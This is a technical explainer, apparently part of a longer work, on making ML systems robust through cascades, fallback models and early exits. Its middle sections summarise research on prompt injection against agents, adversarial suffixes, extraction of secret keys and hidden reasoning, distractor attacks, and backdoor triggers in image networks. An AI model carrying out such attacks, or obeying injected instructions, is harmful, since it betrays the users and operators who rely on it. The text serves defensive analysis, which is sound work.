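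A cascade is hard to monitor because no second model checks the answers it accepts. Mou and colleagues describe a similar problem in their system, which receives the expert's answers only when it defers. They suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback, and a cascade could do the same. Sending a random 1% of accepted inputs to the large model would add 0.07 units to the 4-unit cost of the earlier example. If the models began to disagree more often, the operator would know that the threshold needed attention, without anyone labelling the images. However, disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and it can stay low if both start making the same mistakes.

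## Deferring to a larger model or to longer reasoning

A cascade needs to answer deferred inputs more accurately than its first model would, and engineers can use extra compute to do this in two ways. They can call a model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or they can let the same model write out more reasoning before it answers. With longer reasoning, a cascade can consist of one language model called twice, first with a low token limit and then with a high one.

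### Higher accuracy and smaller losses

Larger models are usually more accurate on clean data, so they can beat a small model on damaged data without being any more robust. This table uses invented numbers to compare a small model with three possible experts.

| Model | Clear weather | Fog | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% |
| Expert A | 90% | 70% | 20 | 22% |
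| Expert B | 90% | 80% | 10 | 11% |
| Expert C | 90% | 55% | 35 | 39% |

Fog lowers the accuracy of the small model and expert A by 20 points each. A is still ten points more accurate than the small model, so deferring every image to it helps as much in fog as in clear weather. B loses less, so its lead over the small model grows to 20 points. C is as accurate as A and B on clean images, but deferring every foggy image to it would lower accuracy by five points. A study that reports only how much accuracy each model loses doesn't show these differences.

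*CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, tried to separate the two effects. Larger versions of one network, DeiT3, lost less accuracy. But the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.358 after the researchers removed the influence of clean accuracy. Read literally, this means that larger models did slightly worse than their clean accuracy would predict, so their whole advantage would come from being more accurate everywhere. They would still be useful experts, like A in the table.

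### Model size and damaged images

The broadest evidence on size comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), who tested 36 image classifiers in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They altered the images with colour shifts, geometric masks, new backgrounds, artistic styles and common corruptions such as noise and blur, then measured the share of its right answers that each model lost. On average, this share was 13.4 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for the same increase in training images. Because larger models tend to have more training data, they also fitted both factors together. Size then accounted for 12.5 points and data for only 0.5.

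The DINOv2 family gives a cleaner comparison because all four models were trained on the same 142 million images. The table shows the share of correct answers each model lost to ordinary corruptions.

| Model | Parameters | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 9.2% | 24.9% | 53.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 6.0% | 16.2% | 38.4% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 3.6% | 9.2% | 23.4% |
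| DINOv2-G | 1,140 million | 3.3% | 7.9% | 19.0% |

Zimmerli and colleagues estimated these shares from overall accuracy, and their estimates were about three points too low where they could check them. That error is small compared with the differences at severity 5. Higher clean accuracy can't explain those differences either, because the largest model would need 2.8 times the clean accuracy of the smallest for both to lose the same number of points. Size did reduce the loss here, but most of the benefit came before the last step up in size. Each step multiplies the parameters by about 3.5 to 4. At severity 5, the first two steps each cut the loss by about 15 points, and the last cut it by 4.4.

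Across model families, size is a poor guide to robustness. PaliGemma has 2.9 billion parameters and lost 57.5% of its right answers at severity 5, more than the smallest DINOv2. SwinV2-L has 198 million parameters and lost 29.4%. An engineer who picks an expert by parameter count could easily choose expert C.

Training a model on the disturbance it is expected to face can also help more than making it larger, and the model needs no extra compute when it runs. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 26-million-parameter network, on images covered with geometric masks. The fine-tuned model came closer to human accuracy on masked images than most of the models they compared with people, but the improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours. The six human participants stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest mask.

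The benefit of size also depends on the task. *REOBench* (2025) compared a smaller and a larger version of two satellite-image models. The larger versions lost less performance on corrupted images when classifying whole scenes, but more when labeling each pixel or locating objects. Results from image classification are therefore weak evidence about driving systems, which mostly need to locate objects.

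### Model size and attacks on language models

The pattern for ordinary noise in text resembles the one for images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites the RUPBench benchmark, on which altered wording affected larger models less. Deliberate attacks are different, because the attacker can search for changes that also work on the larger model.

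In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. The strongest attack optimised this string separately for each model and example. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a model of 12 billion parameters. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, model size made no difference.

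In the spam experiment, the smallest and largest models in that family were both at least 98% accurate on clean emails, so deferring to a larger model would have helped little in normal conditions either.

After safety training, size helped more consistently, and larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacked examples, and on several tasks five rounds of this training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. No model resisted it reliably when the string came at the start.

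This training is done once, whereas a cascade has to run the larger model on every deferred input. Even with this training, attack success rose at every model size tested when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, though the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew.

Two public competitions tested commercial models as agents, which read documents and act through software tools. The main threat was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models and only a limited correlation between robustness and size or capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

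Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the later competition, which drew 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with the models' scores on a hard science test was weak (−0.31) and could be due to chance. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were less vulnerable, with rates of 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

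### Longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) made the main case for reasoning as a defence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and o1-v, a version that accepts images. They varied the reasoning effort they requested from each model and measured how attack success changed with the compute it used. They did not train the models to resist these attacks or tell them what form the attacks would take.

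In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour, and another used a second language model that learned from its failed attempts. The attacks succeeded more often with more examples or attempts, but for any fixed number of examples, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

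The same happened in a more realistic test, where the model answered questions from web pages that contained hidden instructions. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero.

A modest increase in reasoning can make an attack more likely to succeed. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the attack failed at very low compute, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and then succeeded less often as compute increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little reasoning could not carry out the attacker's instructions.

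There were several exceptions:

- **Unclear rules.** Reasoning helped little when a request was close to the edge of what the policy allowed. The attacking model could rephrase a harmful question until an answer no longer clearly broke the rules, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.
- **Direct access to the model.** Some attacks replaced words with optimised vectors, which ordinary users can't submit. More reasoning helped against nearly all of them, but with enough unrestricted vectors the attacker succeeded almost every time.
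- **Altered images.** More reasoning made o1-v more accurate on images with small adversarial changes, but many attacks still worked at the highest level.
- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** One prompt made the models reason less, which left o1-mini in particular more exposed. An operator can at least detect this, because the reasoning is unusually short.

Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, except at the lowest requested effort. In some of these cases, the model was stuck in an unproductive loop. Long reasoning may be a symptom of a difficult case rather than the cause of the failure, but either way a cascade could use unusual length as a signal to defer.

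Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three levels in between differed little. When the researchers took prompts that had succeeded at one level and tried them at the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. By this measure, more reasoning roughly halved the risk.

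Evidence from other models is mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found a marginal benefit from reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none from longer reasoning in o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on at least one model, and 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning, compared with 35% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in their competition even with reasoning on, while Claude Opus 4.5 was less vulnerable with it off. A well-trained model that answers immediately can therefore be safer than a weaker one that reasons.

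### Visible reasoning and tool calls

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached the budget, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it going.

The final answers mostly became more robust as the reasoning budget grew. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret key contained in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to explicit instructions in their prompts about what to ignore or protect, which the models had more room to apply with a larger budget. Refusal of openly harmful requests hardly changed,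 with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% of them at every budget.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure wherever the unwanted text appeared in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to prompt injection by this measure fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Their explanation is that each extra token is another chance for something to slip out. If every token has at least a small probability p of containing it, the probability that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

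1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, the formula gives 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, so the formula explains the direction of the trend better than its size.

Whether the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret key succeeds as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction may be harmless there, because a model can repeat it while deciding to ignore it. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction, so their result doesn't show that reasoning makes final answers less safe. An operator can also hide the reasoning, but attackers can sometimes still recover it. In a public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

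Hiding the reasoning text doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues let models call software tools during their reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases at 100 tokens of reasoning, but in about 87% at 8,000. They simulated the tool calls through prompts because these models had no built-in tool use, so the size of the effect in commercial agents is uncertain.

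Attackers can also divert longer reasoning. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding an unrelated task at the end of a prompt could reduce accuracy by up to 60%. Training against such distractions raised Qwen3-8B's score under attack on AIME, a mathematics contest, from 4.9% to 57.8%. *SecInfer* (2025) found that general methods of using more compute gave only limited protection against prompt injection. Repeated attempts can cancel out ordinary mistakes, which vary from one attempt to the next, but they are less likely to cancel out mistakes caused by an injection, which pushes every attempt towards the attacker's task.

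Longer reasoning can still help with harmful requests that are hard to recognise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose a model had to piece together from parts of a long text. gpt-oss-120b responded safely in 27.0% of cases at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. This fits the earlier results, since extra reasoning can uncover what someone is asking for, even though it can't resolve an unclear rule.

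### Why altered images are harder

o1-v's limited improvement on altered images led to a more general explanation. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* as the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It predicts that extra compute adds more robustness the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the model's training data. A model can reason its way past an attack only if it can still make sense of the input. They note that attacks on o1-v succeeded 46% of the time at first and still 39% at the highest compute shown.

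Their main test compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The versions had no training, light training or extensive training on attacked images. An attacker with full access to the model adjusted the pixels step by step until the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The researchers added compute in a crude way, by repeating up to five times an instruction that helped the model resist the attack.

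Under a strong attack, the repetitions raised the average number of steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained version, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the extensively trained one. When the researchers cut the largest permitted pixel change to a quarter of its original size, the repetitions helped the lightly trained version more, raising its average from 18.8 steps to 27.2. Both results fit the hypothesis, although repeating an instruction is very different from reasoning.

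A second test used actual reasoning. The model labeled 200 attacked images, choosing from 30 labels either directly or after describing what it saw.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, untrained | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, light training | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA, extensive training | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

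McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains on attacked images as statistically significant. This is weaker support than it seems, because a gain that passes a strict test isn't necessarily larger than one that narrowly fails it. The untrained version gained 13 images and the lightly trained one 19. The training itself had a much clearer effect. The attack lowered the untrained version's accuracy by 31.5 points and didn't lower the extensively trained version's at all. However, the training also lowered accuracy on clean images.

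Size did not substitute for that training. On a harder version of the task with 1,000 labels, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 90 billion parameters, fell from 63.5% on clean images to 27.0% on attacked ones, and reasoning added only half a point. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL, which has 72 billion parameters, fell from 57.0% to 13.0%, and reasoning raised it to 18.0%.

The tested model closest to a modern reasoning model was InternVL 3.5, which has 20 billion parameters. Thousands of reasoning tokens improved its accuracy on attacked images significantly only after the researchers retrained the part that converts images into internal features. For a picture of a weevil, the retrained model generated reasoning with 28 mentions of the insect's snout and reached the right answer, while the original model generated reasoning that described the snout as absent.

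The "rich get richer" pattern did not hold for some retrained versions of InternVL, which were already so robust with a single reasoning token that more reasoning added little. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. Extra compute may therefore help most when a model is moderately robust and can interpret the input but still makes avoidable mistakes.

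In another experiment, the researchers had the LLaVA models describe attacked images and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label from the description alone. The untrained model described a water bird as a person swimming, and longer reasoning did not improve Claude's results on that model's descriptions. A cascade should therefore pass on the original input rather than the first model's summary of it.

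### Gains and costs in a cascade

The DINOv2 figures allow a rough estimate of how much deferral helps on corrupted images. Suppose the smallest model is 80% accurate on clean images and the three larger ones 85% (both numbers are invented), and that compute grows in proportion to parameters. If the smallest model uses 1 unit of compute per image, DINOv2-L uses about 13 and DINOv2-G 50. The last two columns show the compute used to defer every image, divided by the number of correct answers gained.

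| Images | Small model | DINOv2-L | DINOv2-G | Units per extra right answer, L | Units per extra right answer, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 270 | 1,000 |
| Severity 1 | 72.6% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 140 | 520 |
| Severity 5 | 37.4% | 65.1% | 68.9% | 50 | 160 |

When images are corrupted, the larger models add more accuracy for their extra compute, as long as they still get many images right. The gain disappears if both models' accuracy collapses, as it did under heavy noise for the pair that Mitra and colleagues tested. DINOv2-L provides most of the benefit with about a quarter of the compute of DINOv2-G, so the largest available model is often not the best one to defer to. These figures assume that the system defers every image, but a system with a confidence threshold would defer only some.

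Deferring to an expert model protects against an attack only if the same input doesn't work on both models. Dziemian and colleagues tried each model's successful attacks on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but those that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. A more robust expert therefore protects well against attacks built for the first model, but an attack that works on the expert will often work on the first model too. Protection is weaker when the two models are closely related. Apart from attacks developed on Opus itself, only those developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time.

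For language models, compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 16,000 tokens uses about as much compute as one with 80 billion that writes 1,600. Returns diminish both for larger models and for longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the rate of safe responses by 37.6 points. Raising it from medium to high added another 15.8 points and more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

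The two options differ more in delay. Engineers can speed up each token by spreading a large model over more chips, but a model normally writes its tokens one after another, so 16,000 tokens take about 160 times as long as 100. If the operator knows an input comes from an untrusted source, such as an unfamiliar web page, the system can skip the quick answer and start with long reasoning. This saves the time the first model would take and doesn't depend on that model's confidence. ChatGPT also sends some messages straight to a reasoning model.

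Delays add up in an ordinary cascade, just as costs do. If the first answer takes one second, the second takes 60 and the deferral rate is 30%, the average delay is 1 + 0.3 × 60 = 19 seconds. But 70% of users get an answer after one second, and the rest wait 61 seconds. A 61-second wait may be acceptable for a research question, but it is too long for a self-driving car, which travels almost 850 metres in that time at 50 km/h.

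## Falling back to a simpler predictor

A car that cannot wait a minute for a slower model can switch to a simpler one. The simpler model is usually less accurate in normal conditions, so switching helps only if a disturbance harms the main model much more. That can happen because the simpler model doesn't use the input that failed, or because its output changes less when an input is slightly wrong.

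### Sensitivity and the crossover point

Sensitivity is how much a model's output can change when its input changes a little. A model f has a sensitivity of at most L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes. Suppose two models use an outdoor thermometer to predict how many kilowatts of heating a building needs. When the thermometer is right, the detailed model is off by at most 2 kW and the smooth model by at most 5 kW. For each degree of change in the reading, the detailed model's prediction changes by at most 3 kW and the smooth model's by at most 0.5 kW. If the thermometer is wrong by d degrees, their errors are therefore at most 2 + 3d kW and 5 + 0.5d kW, respectively.

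| Thermometer error | Detailed model, largest error | Smooth model, largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 2 kW | 5 kW |
| 1 degree | 5 kW | 5.5 kW |
| 2 degrees | 8 kW | 6 kW |
| 4 degrees | 14 kW | 7 kW |

The two limits are equal when 2 + 3d = 5 + 0.5d, which gives d = 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 degrees. Above 1.2 degrees, the smooth model has the better worst case.

Random thermometer errors are less harmful because they sometimes cancel the model's own mistakes. If the two kinds of error are independent and each model's output changes by exactly L per degree, as in a linear model, the squares of their typical sizes add. With typical model errors of 2 and 5 kW and typical thermometer noise of σ degrees, the models are equally good when 4 + 9σ² = 25 + 0.25σ², or σ = 1.55 degrees. An operator who cares about average error should therefore switch later than one who cares about the worst case.

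Low sensitivity alone does not make a good fallback. A model that always predicts the yearly average has zero sensitivity, but relying on it would leave the building cold in January. In a classifier, how easily the label changes depends on the sensitivity relative to the gap between the two highest scores. Dividing every score by ten makes both the sensitivity and the gap ten times smaller, so every label stays as easy to change as before. Certified robustness, a guarantee that no input change below a stated size alters the label, is often based on this comparison.

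To use the crossover, the system also needs to estimate d, which it can't do with a single thermometer. Testing at one noise level isn't enough to choose a model either. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) compared image models trained with more than 20 methods and found that the best ones under milder noise were often significantly worse than the others under stronger noise. At one point on the noise scale, a slight increase in intensity reduced the leading models' accuracy by more than 10% on average. These models differed in training rather than simplicity, so the result supports the existence of a crossover but not the claim that the simpler model does better after it.

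### Dropping the input that failed

If an input disappears, a model that never used it loses nothing, like the camera-only detector in the earlier driving example.

The separation has to cover every step between the sensor and the prediction. Hagbe and colleagues also tested a model for their crop-damage system that shared one internal representation across its tasks. Simulated field corruption lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.787 to 0.654, because the corruption spread through the shared features. A fallback that reuses the first model's early layers has the same weakness.

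*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant et al., 2025) describes a full system of this kind at Trustly, which processes payments from bank accounts. Trustly's fraud model uses data from the customer's bank. The company connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, and some are less reliable than others.

When a bank fails to supply a group of features, the system sends the payment to a model trained without that group. Polleti and colleagues argue that this is more predictable than training the main model to handle missing features, because engineers can measure the fallback's performance beforehand and the outage won't change it.

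If the data arrive but the main model is slow or unavailable, the system can try it again. Whether it does so depends on the payment, the chance of another failure and the extra delay. If the whole decision must take no more than 300 milliseconds and the system waits 100 milliseconds for each answer, three attempts leave no time to call a fallback. The system could stop after two attempts, or it could run the fallback models in parallel with the main one so that their scores are ready. Doing this for every payment wastes compute because many don't need a fallback, so Polleti and colleagues suggest doing it only for selected payments, such as large ones. Retries suit brief glitches, but if the service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load.

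The last step is a small model built into the application server. The paper calls it "client-side" because that server is the client of the model service, not because the model runs on the customer's phone. It uses fewer features and little memory, and it still works when every other model is down.

The fallback models scored up to 9.09% lower than the main model on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model catches fraud without flagging honest payments. The built-in model scored 58.06% lower, but it handles fewer than one in ten million payments, so the loss averaged over all payments is negligible. But the affected payments would probably cluster during a severe outage, when a fraudster has the most to gain.

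Polleti and colleagues don't report how much fraud the system prevented during outages. They also don't compare the fallback models with the obvious alternative of keeping the main model and filling in the missing features with typical values. The case for using one model per missing group of features is sensible but largely untested.

The paper incorrectly gives the maximum number of fallback models needed for N feature groups as N! (N factorial). Each group is either available or missing, so there are 2^N combinations. The main model covers the full set, and the empty set provides no input, which leaves 2^N − 2 possible fallback models. Both formulas give 6 for the three groups in the paper's example, but with four groups the correct maximum is 14 rather than 24, and with ten it is 1,022 rather than 3,628,800.

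Engineers don't have to build a model for every combination of input groups. With N groups, N models that each read a single group can cover every case in which at least one group survives, though each model ignores any other groups that are still available. Polleti and colleagues recommend testing the candidate models and dropping any that add little. If a model that reads only group C does as well as one that reads B and C, engineers should keep the simpler one because it also works when B fails.

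SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an engineering guide, recommends ordering the steps from most capable to most reliable, ending with fixed rules and then a person. In a moving machine, the fixed rules can be a verified controller, which engineers have proved safe in advance. The guide also recommends logging every fallback, since a rising rate suggests that the main model no longer fits its data. It warns that an untested fallback is worse than none, which is a concern for a model like Trustly's last step because normal traffic rarely uses it. Microsoft's design guidance lists two further pitfalls, a fallback that comes too late and one that can't fix the original problem. A backup fraud model that reads the same broken bank feed would have the second problem.

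### Simple models under distribution shift

A disturbance can also leave every input intact and change the relationship between the inputs and the answer. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, worked out when a linear model then beats a flexible one. Suppose both models learn the same straight-line relationship between a blood test and a later symptom score in one hospital. The flexible model also learns a curve, g_s, on top of the line. In a second hospital the true curve is g_t. Leaving out the noise that neither model can predict, the average squared errors there are

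flexible model: ‖g_t − g_s‖²
linear model: ‖g_t‖²

where ‖g‖² is the average of g² over patients. The linear model has the lower error when

A = ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖² < 1/2,

where ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the two curves. The threshold is easiest to see when the second hospital has the same curve at a fraction k of its original strength, so that A = k. The flexible model then adds too much curve and has an error of (1 − k)² × ‖g_s‖². The linear model adds none and has an error of k² × ‖g_s‖². At k = 0.4, these are 0.36 and 0.16 times ‖g_s‖², so leaving out the curve is better. At k = 0.6 the numbers are reversed.

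Flexible models also tend to make larger estimation errors when data are limited, which raises the threshold. Under Lin and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, if the flexible model's extra estimation error is a quarter of ‖g_s‖², the linear model does better whenever A is below 0.625.

The proof assumes that the straight-line part and the mix of patients are the same in both hospitals. If the line changes, the linear model is wrong too. A curve that holds everywhere should stay in the model.

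A test on ship data shows how much this depends on the kind of shift. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) compares neural networks with a simpler symbolic model, developed by the company DeepSea, at predicting a cargo ship's engine power from speed, draft, weather and similar measurements. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in kilowatts) for a standard neural network and the symbolic model.

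| Test data | Neural network | Symbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated power, familiar conditions | 1,084 | 1,120 |
| Simulated power, all combinations of conditions equally common | 1,487 | 1,213 |
| Real power, familiar conditions | 1,296 | 1,403 |
| Real power, shifted conditions | 1,985 | 2,366 |

The symbolic model performed clearly better when the test included combinations of conditions that ships rarely encounter, such as high speed in a storm. A neural network trained on real voyages can learn to rely on the link between bad weather and low speed, which fails when a ship travels fast in bad weather. However, a physics model generated the simulated power, so a symbolic model with similar equations would have an advantage.

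On real data, the symbolic model was less accurate than the neural network even in familiar conditions, and the shift raised its error by 69%, compared with 53% for the network. The shifted data came from a different period with different winds, and marine growth on the hull and drifting sensors can change how much power the ship needs at a given speed during such a period. Lin and colleagues think unmeasured factors like these are one reason learned curves stop working. But marine growth probably raises the power needed at every speed, which would change the simple part of the relationship as well as the detailed part.

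The choice of inputs may matter as much as the form of the model. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) found that predictors were more robust to shifts in easily learned features than to shifts in harder ones. In photographs of faces, for instance, they were more robust to a change in how many people were bald than in how many had big lips. This favours a fallback that relies on a few easily recognised features.

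### Small networks on damaged images

Small networks usually do worse than large ones on the same damaged image. The DINOv2 results in the previous section showed this, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found the same in vision transformers with progressively narrower internal layers. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% for the widest to 50.2% for the narrowest, and accuracy on clean images fell similarly. Resistance to deliberate attacks was poor at every width, so narrowing the networks did not help there either.

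The pattern holds for very small networks too. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) trained networks of three sizes to tell the digit 4 from the digit 9, then blanked out part of each image. F1 scores rose slightly with network size, from 0.847 for size 24 to 0.860 for size 48 and 0.862 for size 64.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) assumes, based on earlier comparisons of image models, that a less accurate model is rarely right on an image that a more accurate one gets wrong. If so, a small network trained on the same images can correct few of the large one's mistakes, even with a perfect rule for switching, though it might still save compute. The assumption is less plausible for a fallback that uses a different sensor, which is a good reason to choose one.

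Simplicity helps if it removes the part of the input that carries the disturbance. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) tested neural networks that compress images. Within a family of models, the ones that compressed most were the most robust to attack. These models tend to have fewer parameters and to blur fine detail, and the blur can erase the small pixel changes an attacker adds. Blurring would not remove a colour shift across the whole image, and it would make an already blurred photograph worse.

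### Early exits

A deep network contains simpler predictors. Engineers can attach a small classifier, called an early exit, to an intermediate layer and use its answer without running the remaining layers. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added six exits to standard image networks and found that an earlier exit was often right when the final layer was wrong, which they call overthinking. In one example, the first exit recognised a banana from its overall shape, while the final layer relied on the exposed tip and labelled it "ice cream".

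The main test used VGG-16, a standard image network, on small pictures in 200 classes. The final layer was right on 59% of the pictures. Counting a picture as correct if any of the seven outputs was right gave 75%. Some of that difference is luck, because seven guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer, but it suggests a good rule for choosing among the outputs could raise accuracy a lot. With the original network unchanged, exiting as soon as an output was confident enough raised accuracy to at most 60.4%. The correct answers that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so this rule usually passed over them.

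Early exits did much better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. A small white square in the corner made a network label almost any picture as a dog. The network's final layer was right on only 12% of the marked pictures, while its fourth exit was right on 87%. Confidence-based exits raised accuracy on these pictures to 84%, because the trigger acted mostly in the last layers and many pictures exited before reaching them.

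Results are much less encouraging for ordinary image corruption, which affects the network from the first layer. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (Mehra, Seto et al., 2022) found that stopping at the first correct exit would raise accuracy on corrupted images by at least 10% over the final layer and use about 40% less compute, but this requires knowing the right answer. Rules that don't require it gained about 1%, largely because corruption made the confidence at each exit less reliable. A stricter confidence threshold kept some images from exiting too early with a wrong answer, but it made others continue past an exit that had been right. Training the network on deliberately altered images reduced both mistakes.

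On average, the deeper layers are also more robust. In *SAFE-KD* (2026), the first exit had an error of 30.2 to 35.4 on corrupted images, depending on the training method, compared with 20.9 to 22.1 at the final layer. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) switched a network's inputs from photographs to clip art. Accuracy fell from 58.2% to 18.2% with a quarter of the full compute, and from 78.9% to 36.0% with three quarters. Always exiting early is therefore a poor response to a damaged or unfamiliar image.

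### When later layers pick up the damage

A disturbance can act mainly in a language model's later layers, as with the backdoor. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models text-classification prompts with wrongly labelled examples. Accuracy was about the same as with correct examples up to a certain layer, then fell, mainly because some attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, copied the false labels.

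With false examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The gain with false examples was much smaller in two other models, at 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 points for GPT-NeoX. The GPT-NeoX gain is within the margin of error.

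A similar effect occurs in software that detects unusual rows in a table, such as records of machine faults. *When Less Compute Is More* (Zhou and Akoglu, 2026) studied pretrained detectors that score new rows by comparing them with reference rows. If the reference rows include faults, a similar new fault looks normal. When a near-copy of a fault was planted among the reference rows, the copy's influence on the score grew with depth, and the drop in accuracy closely tracked this growth (a correlation of 0.99).

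The table shows results for one detector, OutFormer, on 690 datasets. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random unusual row above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The polluted reference rows contained faults at about their natural rate.

| Method | Clean reference rows | Polluted reference rows |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 layers | 0.740 | 0.580 |
| Always exit after layer 5 | 0.745 | 0.587 |
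| Learned rule for choosing the exit | 0.761 | 0.617 |
| Best exit for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.802 | 0.719 |

The learned rule recovered about a third of the possible gain on clean data and slightly more than a quarter on polluted data. The last row is optimistic because the best of ten scores partly reflects luck. A fixed exit helped OutFormer a little, but it lowered the score of another detector, TACTIC, from 0.736 to 0.603 on the same clean datasets. The right depth varies between models and datasets, so it has to be chosen carefully.

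In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) combine early exits with dropping the suspect input. Their model exits at the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer does, the model discards the supplied text and answers the question without it. They choose the threshold on labelled examples so that, on average, using the text lowers accuracy by no more than a set amount compared with ignoring it. The guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts, and it holds only if new prompts resemble the labelled ones.

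In a reading test, the system discarded the text on 3.0% of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of those with a useful one. It was therefore selective, but it kept nearly all the misleading passages. When it did discard one, the new answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. Wynn and colleagues also had to forbid exits in the first half of the network, where the model was often confident and wrong.

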